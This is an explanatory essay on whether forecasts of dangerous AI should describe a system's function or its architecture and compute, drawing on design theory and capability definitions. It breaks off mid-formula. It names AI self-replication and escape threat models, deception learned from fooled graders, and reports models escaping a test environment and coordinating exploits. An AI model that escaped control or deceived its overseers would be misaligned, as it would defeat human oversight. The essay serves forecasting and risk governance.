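# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities by function rather than by architecture

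## Two ways to word a forecast of dangerous AI

A forecast of dangerous AI is a dated prediction that artificial intelligence will become able to do some serious harm. Companies that build AI, the bodies that test it and the governments that regulate it all plan around such forecasts. Whoever writes one has to choose how to describe the danger. The forecaster can describe what a future system will be able to do, for example copy itself onto new machines or change how people vote. Or the forecaster can describe the model that is supposed to do it, by its internal design, say, or by how much calculation went into making it. Here are two forecasts about the same danger, an AI program that spreads out of its operators' reach:

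- By the end of 2028, some AI system can keep copies of itself running on machines it obtained itself.
- By the end of 2028, a transformer trained with ten times today's compute will exist and be dangerous.

A transformer is the network design inside most of today's leading models, and compute is the amount of calculation. Different events would make the two forecasts true, even though one person could believe both for the same reasons. Suppose a program with some other internal design starts copying itself from server to server in 2027. The replication forecast would then have come true, but not the transformer forecast. Or suppose a company trains the big transformer, and it is very good at breaking into computer networks but can't keep a copy of itself running for an hour. Most people would call that model dangerous, so the transformer forecast would come true even though the danger its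 author had in mind never appeared.

The replication forecast specifies a function, which is an effect that a system has in stated surroundings, described without explaining how the system produces it. The transformer forecast specifies properties of a model. Design theorists make a related distinction between a thing's function and its structure, and add a third term, behaviour, for what the thing measurably does. Both forecasts are technology forecasts in the ordinary sense. The definition in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) covers both the characteristics and the performance of a machine or technique, so it allows either wording.

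### Models, systems and how people measure them

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers set up a neural network, a web of simple processing units, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the outputs improve. The architecture is the design of the network, meaning which units it has and how they connect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, most leading models are transformers, an architecture whose "attention" mechanism helps a model pick out the relevant parts of its input. Models that share an architecture and a training recipe, and differ mainly in scale or version, form a model family.

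Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of data. A language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for desirable outputs such as a correct proof. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across all stages, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training the largest models takes more than 10^26 FLOP.

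A model alone only returns outputs. To rent a server or send an email, it has to be part of a system, which is the model plus the tools, prompts, memory and permissions it runs with. The software that lets the model use tools and work in many steps is called the scaffold. With more computing power at run time, the model can also work through more intermediate steps before it answers. Two systems with the same model can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier capability improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, but that between early 2025 and early 2026 they came increasingly from refinement after pretraining and from extra compute at run time.

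Testers find out what a system can do by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise among the things that substantially change a result.

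Determining whether a model with a high score puts anyone in danger requires a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about and what each step requires. CSIS treats an AI skill as a dangerous capability once it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. By that definition, the same model can be a serious danger when a state weapons programme uses it and almost none when a novice does, because the programme already has the materials and laboratories.

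### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has six parts. The first is the bearer, which is the model, system, or group of systems the forecast is about. The next four are what is predicted of the bearer, the threshold (how much of it), the conditions under which it has to happen, and the date. The sixth is the resolution rule, a test fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true. Authors often leave out some of these parts, and the opening pair of forecasts leaves out many.

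| Part | Replication forecast | Transformer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | any AI system, of any design | a model with one architecture |
| Thing predicted | can keep copies running on machines it obtained itself | exists, and is dangerous |
| Threshold | blank: how many copies, for how long? | ten times today's training compute; blank for "dangerous" |
| Conditions | blank: what tools, money, network access and human help? | blank: dangerous in whose hands, with what tools? |
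| Date | end of 2028 | end of 2028 |
| Resolution rule | blank | blank |

The two forecasts differ in what kind of system they describe, what they predict and the threshold they set. "Some AI system" covers any scaffold and any amount of run-time compute, while "a transformer" refers to the network alone. A generous reader could also apply the replication forecast to a group of systems, so a careful author would specify beforehand whether groups count. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate exploits. A forecast about what "a model" will do would have been hard to score against these events because they involved several models.

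The word "can" makes the replication forecast a claim about what a system could do if someone set it to the task and gave it a fair chance. The forecast could come true in a laboratory, without any copy ever getting out. A forecast that copies will spread is a further claim, because it also depends on whether anyone, or any system, tries to spread them.

The blank resolution rules are the easiest fault to spot and the hardest to repair. Metaculus is a website where the public posts probabilities on future events. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could tell definitively if the event had happened. One of the site's examples of a question that does not clearly pass is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. "Be dangerous"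 has the same problem, because the clairvoyant would see everything and still have to ask what the author meant. "Machines it obtained itself" is better but still ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a server counts if the system paid for it with an account its operators had set up.

The transformer forecast is two claims joined by "and". Forecasters can make the claim about existence quite precise. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP and the deadline at 1 June 2027. The developer's own statement decides whether a model qualifies. Without one, the organisers use an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and if there is no estimate, they consult experts. Someone who knew the future would have little trouble resolving the question. But the question does not test for danger, because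 a model in any field would count, including an image generator.

Whether the model will exist may be the easy part of the transformer forecast too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of leading systems. At that pace, a tenfold increase starting in December 2026 would take about twenty months, until the summer of 2028. Someone who accepts the trend and expects transformers to stay in use has little left to be unsure about except whether such a model would be dangerous, and the forecast sets no threshold, conditions or rule for that part.

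Forecasts by function can be just as vague. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this, Clark means a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. The forecast applies to any AI system, regardless of architecture or compute. But Clark gives no test for "plausibly", so two fair-minded people could look at the same laboratory in 2028 and disagree about whether it had such a system.

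A precise rule can also fail to capture what the asker wants to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a question misaligned when its literal wording diverges from its intent, but accepts a stand-in if it carries substantial information about what the asker cares about. The wording of a question cannot settle how much a given amount of training compute reveals about danger, which is a matter of fact.

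### The range between architecture and effect

The two opening wordings sit near opposite ends of a range, and most published forecasts fall in the middle. Forecasts at one end describe the network, for example as "a transformer", while those at the other end describe an effect in the world. Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* describes an effect, sets a deadline of 2030, and compares the spread to that of a computer virus.

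Training compute falls between architecture and function as a way to word a forecast. A developer can spend 10^27 operations on any architecture, and on a model that writes software or one that draws pictures, so you can't tell from the number alone how the model is built or what it can do. Pretraining loss is a little closer to function, because it measures how well the model predicts text. But networks of different designs can reach the same loss, and a loss figure isn't enough to determine whether a system could find a server to run on.

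*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains why these quantities became popular stand-ins for capability. Loss falls predictably as training compute rises. Compute is also easy to count and possible to detect, and governments can deny people access to it because few companies make the chips. The paper compares compute to uranium enrichment, which is a point of control for nuclear weapons. But it objects that counting training operations leaves out run-time compute, and proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute as a rough correction. That measure still doesn't describe architecture or harm, but it reflects some of what happens when people use the model.

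A forecast can also be about test results, which are closer to effects than FLOP counts are. For example, forecasters on Metaculus have predicted the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a capability index, on a set date. The gap between a score and an effect can still be large. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial of 153 people in a real laboratory, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages of the work.

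Forecasts do not quite fall along a single range, because one can name a specific system and still describe the predicted capability by function. Metaculus' *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023) covers only one company's next product, but it describes the capability by function. The question resolves according to whether a named evaluator, the Alignment Research Center, finds that GPT-5 has the capability. The 106 forecasters put the chance at 1.8%. That figure would be a poor guide to whether any system at all would have the capability by the same date.

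### Who decides what

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises by several developers that if a model has capability X, they will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky calls the capability in such a promise a tripwire and proposes six, all worded by function. One is the ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Another is the ability to dramatically increase how many votes a dollar of professional persuasion can change. Some safeguards take a long time to build, above all protection of the weights against a capable thief, so a company has to start on them before any of its models has the capability, and it uses a forecast to decide when.

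Karnofsky points out that most tests of dangerous capabilities are far easier than the harmful task itself. A model that fails an easy test is reassuringly weak, but once models pass, the test no longer clearly shows whether they are safe or dangerous. Karnofsky therefore wants evaluators to work out the hardest test that is practical to run, such as having a model coach an amateur through a harmless job as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test is costly and slow to prepare, so an evaluator who expects the capability in 2028 will prioritize the work differently from one who expects it in 2035.

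Lawmakers must decide whom to regulate and by what measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the presumption does not account for run-time compute. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

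A regulator that sets a fixed compute threshold also needs a forecast of how many models will exceed it, so that it can plan how many staff to hire. Epoch AI dates the first model it knows of above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, and projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the state's governor, groups possible legal thresholds into four types: developer size, training cost (including compute), the model's test results, and its impact once people use it. The report mentions architecture as one way models differ, but does not base any of the four types on it. It also compares when each quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results are available only after the model exists, and impact is known only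 after release, which is too late for any rule about handling training data.

People preparing for the same dangers already word them differently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts the capability thresholds in the company frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with regulators' use of training compute as a proxy. Few writers have examined the choice of wording directly, and the relevant arguments are scattered across design theory, the philosophy of artefacts, technology forecasting and AI evaluation. By the National Research Council's standard, a forecast succeeds if the decisions people base on it turn out better than the ones they would have made without it. The question is whether a forecast of dangerous AI better meets that standard when it describes what some system will be able to do or when it describes the model expected to do it.

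## Function, behaviour and structure in design theory

The distinction between what a thing is for and what it is made of comes from design research, the study of how engineers, architects and programmers design things. Between 1984 and 1986, John Gero developed an influential version called the Function-Behaviour-Structure (FBS) ontology. An ontology here is a short list of the basic kinds of thing that people in a field need to distinguish. *Design Prototypes* (Gero, 1990) presented FBS to AI researchers, some of whom hoped to automate parts of design.

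Many researchers at the time already separated a design's structure from its behaviour, meaning how it works or performs. But many of them also used "function" to mean the behaviour the designer intended. In *The Function-Behaviour-Structure Ontology of Design*, Gero and Kannengiesser (2014) reject that usage because it makes function a kind of behaviour, and they want categories that do not overlap.

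They define function as what an artefact is for. Behaviour is what it does, meaning the attributes that someone can derive from its structure and usually measure. Structure is its components and their relationships. Gero's 1990 article uses the example of a window. Its structure is the glazing, the frame and the way they fit together. Its behaviours include how much light and air it lets through, and its functions include providing daylight, controlling ventilation and giving people a view.

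### Deriving behaviour and ascribing function

An engineer can work out how much light a window transmits from the type and thickness of the glass and some facts about the surroundings. Kannengiesser and Zhu (2009) point out in *An ontologically-based evaluation of software design methods* that light transmission depends on the light sources outside as well as on the window. If two engineers get different results for the same window and the same sunlight, at least one of them has made a mistake.

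The same two engineers can disagree about the window's function without either being wrong. People ascribe a function to an artefact by connecting their own goals to its measurable effects. Kannengiesser (2009), in *An Ontological Basis for Design Methods*, gives the example of an alarm clock, to which people generally ascribe the function of waking someone up. The clock's behaviour is a loud noise at a set time. Someone who sets the same clock for noon as a reminder to take a pill ascribes a different function to the same noise. An engineer with a complete list of the clock's parts could predict the noise, but would have to ask the people who use the clock to find out its function.

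A thing's function is easy to confuse with how it works, which Ho (2022) calls its "functioning" in *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance*. A kettle's function is to produce boiled water, while its functioning includes the current that flows into the heating element and the heat that passes into the water.

Function cannot be read off structure. Most people who see a chair know at once what it is for, but Gero attributes this to experience. Once people have learned to connect a structure with a function, they find the connection hard to unlearn, and the name of the structure can even come to mean the function. Gero's example is Xerox, a copier brand that was becoming a word for copying. Designers sometimes go straight from function to structure by looking up a standard part in a catalogue. Gero allows this as an exception for single components but does not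 count it as designing. Similarly, when a forecaster writes "a transformer", readers may take it to mean "a dangerous AI". That inference could well be a good one, but it would rest on what earlier transformers did, because danger is not part of the definition of a transformer.

Experience also misleads people when something with a familiar function has an unfamiliar structure. Ho discusses the Balans chair, a kneeling chair that is perhaps 90% unlike an ordinary one. An earlier computer program recognised both kinds of chair, but only because its designers had written a separate list of visual features for each. In Ho's view, the program had no definition of what makes something a chair. It would have needed another list for the next unusual design, and people can also sit on tables, stones and boxes.

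### The eight processes, applied to a turbocharger

Gero and Kannengiesser use a turbocharger to illustrate eight processes that, in their view, make up all designing. In a turbocharger, exhaust gas from a car engine spins a turbine, which turns a compressor on the same shaft. The compressor pushes extra air into the engine, so the engine can burn more fuel and produce more power.

They split behaviour into two kinds. Expected behaviour (Be) is the performance that the designer thinks will achieve the function. Behaviour derived from structure (Bs) is the performance of the design that the designer actually came up with. With F for function, S for structure, R for the client's requirements and D for a description such as a drawing, the eight processes are:

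1. Formulation (R → F, F → Be). A car company wants more power from a particular engine. It specifies the air flow and efficiency at a range of engine speeds, the maximum dimensions and the position of the connections. The designer adds reliability and low manufacturing cost from experience, and translates reliability into a range of acceptable thermal strength.
2. Synthesis (Be → S). The designer settles the dimensions and materials of the parts, and draws, models or builds the result.
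3. Analysis (S → Bs). Engineers simulate how the turbine copes with heat, and measure pressures and temperatures in a prototype.
4. Evaluation (Be ↔ Bs). The designer compares the two kinds of behaviour. If the turbine's pressure ratio is too low for the required air flow, the designer may enlarge the turbine wheel and go through synthesis, analysis and evaluation again.
5. Documentation (S → D). The designer produces drawings for the manufacturer, along with performance charts for the car company.
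6. Reformulation of structure (S → S′). After studying a competitor's product, say, the designer allows much smaller dimensions than before, which opens up a new family of turbochargers.
7. Reformulation of behaviour (S → Be′). The designer notices that some water turbines have adjustable inlets, decides that the turbocharger's air flow should be adjustable too, and adds movable vanes.
8. Reformulation of function (S → F′, via Be). The designer decides that the turbocharger should also support an engine with much hotter exhaust, and may then have to choose a tougher material for the turbine.

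Designers never compare function with structure directly. Evaluation compares the expected behaviour with the structure's behaviour, so it can only be as good as the formulation that set the expected behaviour. A turbocharger could deliver the specified air flow at every engine speed and still disappoint the driver if the designer had misjudged how much air the extra power would take. Writing a resolution rule for a forecast is also formulation. "Can keep copies running on machines it obtained itself" describes a function, and "keeps three copies running for a week on rented servers" would be an expected behaviour that a tester can check.

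The three reformulations all start from an existing structure. Gero noted that a new structure can have useful behaviours that the designer did not expect, and that the designer may then change the function to take advantage of them. So a list of functions drawn up before the structure exists may be incomplete.

Gero and Kannengiesser later revised the framework in *The situated function-behaviour-structure framework* (2004) to try to account for changes in a designer's circumstances during the work. They distinguish the world outside the designer, the designer's interpretation of it, and the world the designer expects to bring about, which breaks the eight processes down into twenty. They also separate the client's written requirement from the designer's understanding of it, which explains how two designers can start from the same brief and pursue different functions. Their 2014 chapter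 cites a study in which software engineers designing lift controls kept discovering new requirements while they worked on partial solutions.

### A language-model agent in the same terms

Kannengiesser and Zhu apply function, behaviour and structure to software. The functions of a word processor include storing and displaying text, and its behaviours include the time it takes to save a document. They divide structure into macro-structure and micro-structure. Macro-structure covers the components that a designer lists individually, which for software means the program's architecture. Micro-structure covers components too fine to list, so the designer uses a label instead, such as the type of glass in a window or the programming language of a word processor.

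The next example is an AI agent that looks for security flaws in a company's software before release. The agent's numbers in this table are invented.

| Category | Turbocharger | Flaw-finding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | get more power from the engine | let the company release software with fewer flaws that attackers can exploit |
| Expected behaviour | air flow and efficiency within set ranges at each engine speed | finds at least 60 of 100 planted flaws in a test program within a day, with at most 10 false alarms |
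| Structure | turbine, compressor and shaft, with their dimensions and materials | a language model with its architecture and weights, a scaffold, a tool for running code, permission to read the company's files, run-time compute |
| Behaviour derived from structure | air flow, pressures and temperatures in simulations and prototype tests | finds 64 planted flaws, with 35 false alarms |

The agent finds enough flaws but raises too many false alarms. Suppose the designer changes the scaffold so that the agent has to try exploiting each suspected flaw on a copy of the program and discard any that it cannot exploit. The false alarms fall to 4 and the agent still finds 61 flaws, so it now passes. The designer has changed the structure of the system without altering the model's architecture or weights.

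The agent's behaviour still follows from its structure and surroundings, but in practice somebody has to run the agent to find out what that behaviour is. Gero and Kannengiesser say engineers can derive the turbocharger's behaviour by computation, physical measurement or, for very simple cases, human reasoning. An engineer can't read through billions of weights and reason out how many flaws the agent will find. In Kannengiesser and Zhu's terms, the weights are micro-structure, which engineers refer to with a label such as the model's name. "Type of glass" is also a label, and engineers can use it to look up how much light the glass transmits, but they can't look up a new model's behaviour by its name until somebody has tested the model.

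After the change to the scaffold, the agent also produces a working attack for every flaw it reports. A criminal who obtained the agent could use this same behaviour to break into other people's networks, and would ascribe that function to it. The agent's parts and test score would stay the same. Whether a harm the designer never wanted should be called a "function" is a separate question.

### Function-means trees

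A designer often wants to compare several ways of achieving a function before choosing one. One method for this is the function-means tree, which goes back at least to a 1980 dissertation on machine design by the Danish engineer Mogens Myrup Andreasen. The designer puts a function at the top and lists alternative means of achieving it underneath. Each means requires further functions, each of those has its own alternative means, and so on down. A small tree for engine power could look like this:

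- Function: get more power from the engine
  - Means: larger cylinders
    - Function: fit a larger engine into the car
  - Means: more air in the existing cylinders
    - Function: keep the compressed air cool
    - Function: drive a compressor
      - Means: a turbine in the exhaust (a turbocharger)
        - Function: withstand the heat of the exhaust
        - Function: lubricate a very fast shaft
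      - Means: a belt from the engine
        - Function: stop the belt from slipping
      - Means: an electric motor
        - Function: supply enough current

Alternative means have an "or" between them because any one of them will do, while the functions under a single means have an "and" because all of them are required. For example, a designer who chooses to force more air into the cylinders has to drive a compressor and keep the air cool.

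Whether something is a function or part of a means depends on where in the tree you are looking from. Driving a compressor is a function to an engineer choosing between a turbine, a belt and a motor, but to the vehicle's driver it is part of one way to get more power. Functions lower down also depend on the choices above them. "Withstand the heat of the exhaust" does not specify what the turbine is made of, but it applies only if the design puts a turbine in the exhaust.

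A forecast can describe a function and still depend on one particular means. An agent could find an exploitable flaw in a program by reading its source code, by feeding it random inputs until it crashes, or by comparing it with a list of known flaws. Suppose a forecaster who worries about flaw-finding predicts that AI will be able to understand very large programs. That prediction describes a function, but one that serves the first of these means. It could turn out false even while an agent that relies on random inputs finds many flaws.

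Kannengiesser describes a related method, the morphological matrix, in which the designer lists the functions in rows and writes the possible solutions beside each one. Five functions with four solutions each give 4^5, or 1,024, combinations, which the designer then searches for feasible ones. The matrix has no hierarchy, so unlike the tree, it does not show which functions are needed only because of an earlier choice. A forecaster could also attach probabilities to the tree's branches.

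### Whether Gero's "function" has one meaning

Vermaas and Dorst (2007), in *On the conceptual framework of John Gero's FBS-model*, find two problems in the work of Gero and his collaborators. The model has no stable definition of function, and it is meant both to describe how designers work and to prescribe how they could work better. *Two ontology driven formalisations of functions*, a later comparison of engineering approaches, cites their analysis and summarises the first problem by saying that the meaning of function in Gero's work "has changed back and forth".

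Some of the instability is visible within the 1990 article, which uses "function" in three different senses. Gero describes functions as requirements that embody what people expect of the future artefact, but also writes of artefacts "generating" functions. He then cites a definition from another field, in which function is the relation between a user's goal and a system's behaviour. A requirement can exist before the artefact does, but an artefact must exist before it can generate anything, and a relation between a goal and a behaviour needs both a user and a working system. A turbocharger fitted to the wrong engine, where it adds no power, has the function of adding power if functions are requirements, but not if they are effects.

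The model is hard to test because it is meant both to describe how designers work and to advise them. If a study found that good architects jump straight from function to structure, that would be evidence against the model as a description. But someone who reads it as advice could reply that those architects would do better to slow down.

Gero shares this problem with the design researcher Goel and collaborators, who gave three different characterisations of function in succession, according to *Two ontology driven formalisations of functions*. Other authors stick to a single meaning, so the ambiguity appears only when engineers exchange knowledge with people who use another method. Forecasters could easily have the same problem, since two of them can each use "capability" consistently and still mean different things by it.

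The 2014 chapter by Gero and Kannengiesser bears on both criticisms, though it does not cite Vermaas and Dorst. It defines function as "what the artefact is for", as do Kannengiesser's paper and Kannengiesser and Zhu's, so the wording had settled by then. The chapter also offers evidence that the categories describe real designing. Researchers recorded designers thinking aloud and sorted their remarks into requirements, functions, the two kinds of behaviour, structure and descriptions. In a wide range of these studies, all or nearly all of the design-related remarks fitted one of these categories. Because the categories were the same each time, the researchers could compare professions, and they found that architects gave more of their attention to function than software designers and mechanical engineers did.

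This is decent evidence that the categories are usable, but much weaker evidence that "function" has one meaning, because more remarks will fit a loosely defined category than a strict one. The settled wording also leaves some overlap between function and behaviour. The chapter's examples list being time-efficient among the functions of editing software and response times among its behaviours. Those look like nearly the same property, described first as something people want and then as something they measure.

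### Three other accounts of function

In *Function in Device Representation* (2000), the AI researchers B. Chandrasekaran and John Josephson distinguish two senses of function. The first is a role that a device plays in its environment and that someone intends or desires. In this sense, a turbocharger's function is to get more air into the engine. The second, device-centred sense describes the device's own workings, so the turbocharger's function is to turn the compressor when exhaust gas flows through the turbine.

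They also argue that engineers should state the "mode of deployment", meaning how the artefact is connected to its surroundings, which people often leave out. A turbocharger, for example, has no effect on an engine unless it is connected to one. Someone can specify an effect on the surroundings before any device exists, and then attribute the function to whatever object produces that effect. A stone that holds a door open has that function for the person who put it there, even though nobody designed it or wrote instructions for it.

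Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, philosophers of technology, start from use instead. In *Technical Functions* (2010) they define a use plan as a series of actions, including handling an artefact, meant to achieve a goal. Roughly, a person can ascribe a capacity to an artefact as its function under three conditions. First, the person believes that the artefact has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. Second, the person can justify those beliefs. Third, the people who developed the plan chose the artefact for that capacity and passed the plan on to others.

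Since a justified belief can be false, this account can assign a function to an artefact that doesn't work. A new turbocharger with a hidden crack has the function of adding power even if it will never add any, whereas it would lack that function under an account that requires an actual effect. However, the stone used as a doorstop may not have the function of holding the door open if someone just kicked it into place once and never told anybody about using it that way.

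In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher of science Robert Cummins explains what a whole system can do by what its parts can do. A part's function is the capacity that the explanation relies on. The heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump, because pumping is how the heart helps to move blood around the body. This definition does not refer to goals or users, so a part can have a function that nobody intended, wanted or knew about. Suppose training has produced a group of units inside the flaw-finding model that responds whenever a program fails to check the length of an input. If the best explanation of how the agent finds flaws relies on those units, then detecting unchecked inputs is their function, even though no designer put them there and no use plan mentions them.

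A common objection is that this account counts too many effects as functions. The heart makes a noise, for example, and the noise contributes to the body's capacity to make sounds that a doctor can hear through a stethoscope. Cummins answers that an analysis is worth giving only when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity they explain, or different in kind from it. This condition excludes many silly functions, but it also makes a part's function depend on what an investigator finds worth explaining.

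Gero and Kannengiesser list affordability among the functions of a house, and Kannengiesser and Zhu explicitly include reliability and ease of maintenance as functions. These would fit awkwardly into all three of these accounts. People want a house to be affordable, but it is hard to see affordability as an effect the house has on its surroundings or as a part's contribution to a larger process.

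The replication forecast uses "function" in a sense close to Chandrasekaran and Josephson's effect on the surroundings, except that nobody has to want the effect. Cummins's account doesn't require anyone to want it either, but it requires explaining the whole system in terms of its parts, and a forecaster in 2026 does not know the parts of a system that may be built in 2028. Mode of deployment corresponds to the conditions that the replication forecast left unspecified. An agent that can rent servers with a company's credit card may contain the same model as one on an offline test machine, so a forecaster has to specify which situation the forecast covers.

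## In what sense a dangerous capability is a function

Gero defines a function as what an artefact is for. By that definition, self-replication, escape and deception are not functions, because nobody designs a language model for those purposes. They are things the model would do, which makes them behaviours. The distinction matters for forecasting because engineers derive behaviour from structure in Gero's scheme, so someone who accepts that AI hazards are behaviours might conclude that a forecast should describe the structure they come from.

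How serious this objection is depends on what gives a thing its function. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists several answers from philosophers: the designer's intentions, the users' goals and practices, the part a thing plays in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. These answers disagree about the following invented cases:

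- **Misuse:** a fraudster gets an ordinary office assistant to write letters that seem to come from a bank.
- **Unintended ability:** a model trained for long programming jobs turns out to be able to copy its own weights to a rented server.
- **Intended ability with two uses:** a security firm's agent writes working attacks, because the firm wants proof that the flaws it finds are real.

| What gives a thing its function | Fraudulent letters | Copying its own weights | Working attacks |
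|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | no | no | yes, as proof of a flaw, but not as a way to break in |
| User's plan | yes, if the fraudster has good reason to expect success and passes the plan on | not until somebody plans to use it | yes |
| History of selection | only once fraudsters keep choosing the assistant for its letters | only if training rewarded it | yes |
| Causal role in a path to harm | yes | yes | yes |

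A definition of function based on selection history can include some hazards that nobody wanted. If human graders reward answers that fool them, training selects the model partly for fooling graders, and deception becomes one of its functions. An ability that appears as a by-product of training was not selected for, so it is not a function under this definition.

Causal role covers all three cases. In Cummins's account, a part's function is what it contributes to a whole. That whole can be the threat model instead of the machine, so we don't need to know the parts of a machine that nobody has built yet. The parts of the threat model are the steps on the way to harm. For an AI program that spreads beyond its operators' control, the steps might be getting access to a computer, installing a copy, paying the bills and surviving attempts to shut it down. Whatever installs the copy has that function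 in the threat model, however it works inside and whether or not anyone intended it.

The CSIS condition that a dangerous skill must weaken an obstacle helps keep this definition from covering too many skills. Nearly every threat model requires the AI to read instructions, for example, but being unable to read rarely stops a criminal. Still, a capability has a function of this kind only relative to a path that somebody has described, so forecasters will miss hazards on paths that nobody has thought of. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a narrow capability can matter a great deal when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. Whether a skill has a dangerous role can therefore depend on where people install the system.

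A strict follower of Gero could still call all of this behaviour, but the conclusion about structure would not follow. An architect can specify a window's behaviour, such as letting through 70% of the light, without saying what its glass should be made of. A forecaster can likewise describe self-replication without describing the model.

### What "can" means

A forecast of what a system can do also needs a definition of "can". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the view, which they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. Background conditions are the features of a test other than the question itself, such as the prompt style and the tools. On this view, one failure with a bad prompt doesn't prove inability, but flukes also count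 as capabilities. If a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34 but tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the model will reliably give the right answer without doing any addition.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about "trying". In their thin sense, a model tries to do X when X is the best explanation of what its output is directed at, which does not require the model to have intentions. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of test questions whenever it tries. To test for trying, an evaluator changes the question in a way that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, and checks that the output changes. The evaluator also makes a change that doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, and checks that the output stays the same. Outputs that fail these checks don't count for or against the capability.

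This analysis distinguishes inability from refusal. A model that declines to write malware hasn't tried and failed, so its refusal isn't evidence that it can't. The test has limits. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, and if only a handful of outputs pass the checks, they are weak evidence of reliability. The phrase "some set of background conditions" is also too broad for a forecast, because it leaves open what help the model gets. A forecaster needs a narrower claim about what a model can do in a particular deployment, which Harding and Sharadin also allow.

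Several recent definitions replace "reliably" with a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability separately for each problem, by the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The model lacks the capability if that chance is below about 0.023 and has it if the chance is at least 0.125. The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule that if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/128. At the upper threshold, one attempt in eight succeeds on average.

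They then consider a problem with five steps, where the model gets each step right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. By their definition, the model is capable of each step but not of the whole problem. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, the chance of getting all five right rises to about 0.17, which is above the upper threshold.

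Whether a success rate of 0.0024 amounts to inability depends on how many attempts the system gets. In 128 independent attempts, it has about a 73% chance of failing every time, so a tester would probably see no successes. In 1,000 attempts, it has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The system would therefore be useful to an attacker who can try 1,000 times without getting caught, but not to one who gets a single chance.

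*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses two scores. The ceiling is the share of tasks that a model solves on at least one attempt, and the floor is the share it solves on every attempt. In the paper's invented example, a model that solves nine of ten tasks at least once in four attempts, but none of them every time, has a ceiling of 90% and a floor of 0%. Forecasters should look at the ceiling for harms that allow retries, and give more weight to the floor when one mistake would expose the plan. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as a measurable behaviour whose average score stays above a baseline when the wording of the prompt changes slightly. An average alone would not distinguish a model that always solves the same tenth of the problems from one that solves every problem a tenth of the time.

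Definitions also differ in what the tester supplies. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task X as P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), the probability of success when the tester sets the task's prerequisites, A, to a chosen state, a. The tester can leave the model to work out the prerequisites, supply them correctly or supply false ones. A replication test measures how well an agent installs a copy of itself, and if the tester doesn't supply a rented server, it also measures whether the agent can get one. Testers could therefore report very different numbers for "replication capability" depending on whether they supplied the server.

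### Propensity and affordance

Capability is what a system can do and propensity is what it tends to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it informally. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the contrast mathematical. They take their model of capability from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

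Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a controls how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. The chance of success is one half when θ equals b, and it always increases with θ.

More of a propensity can hurt. For a propensity θ, they give each task a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two such curves:

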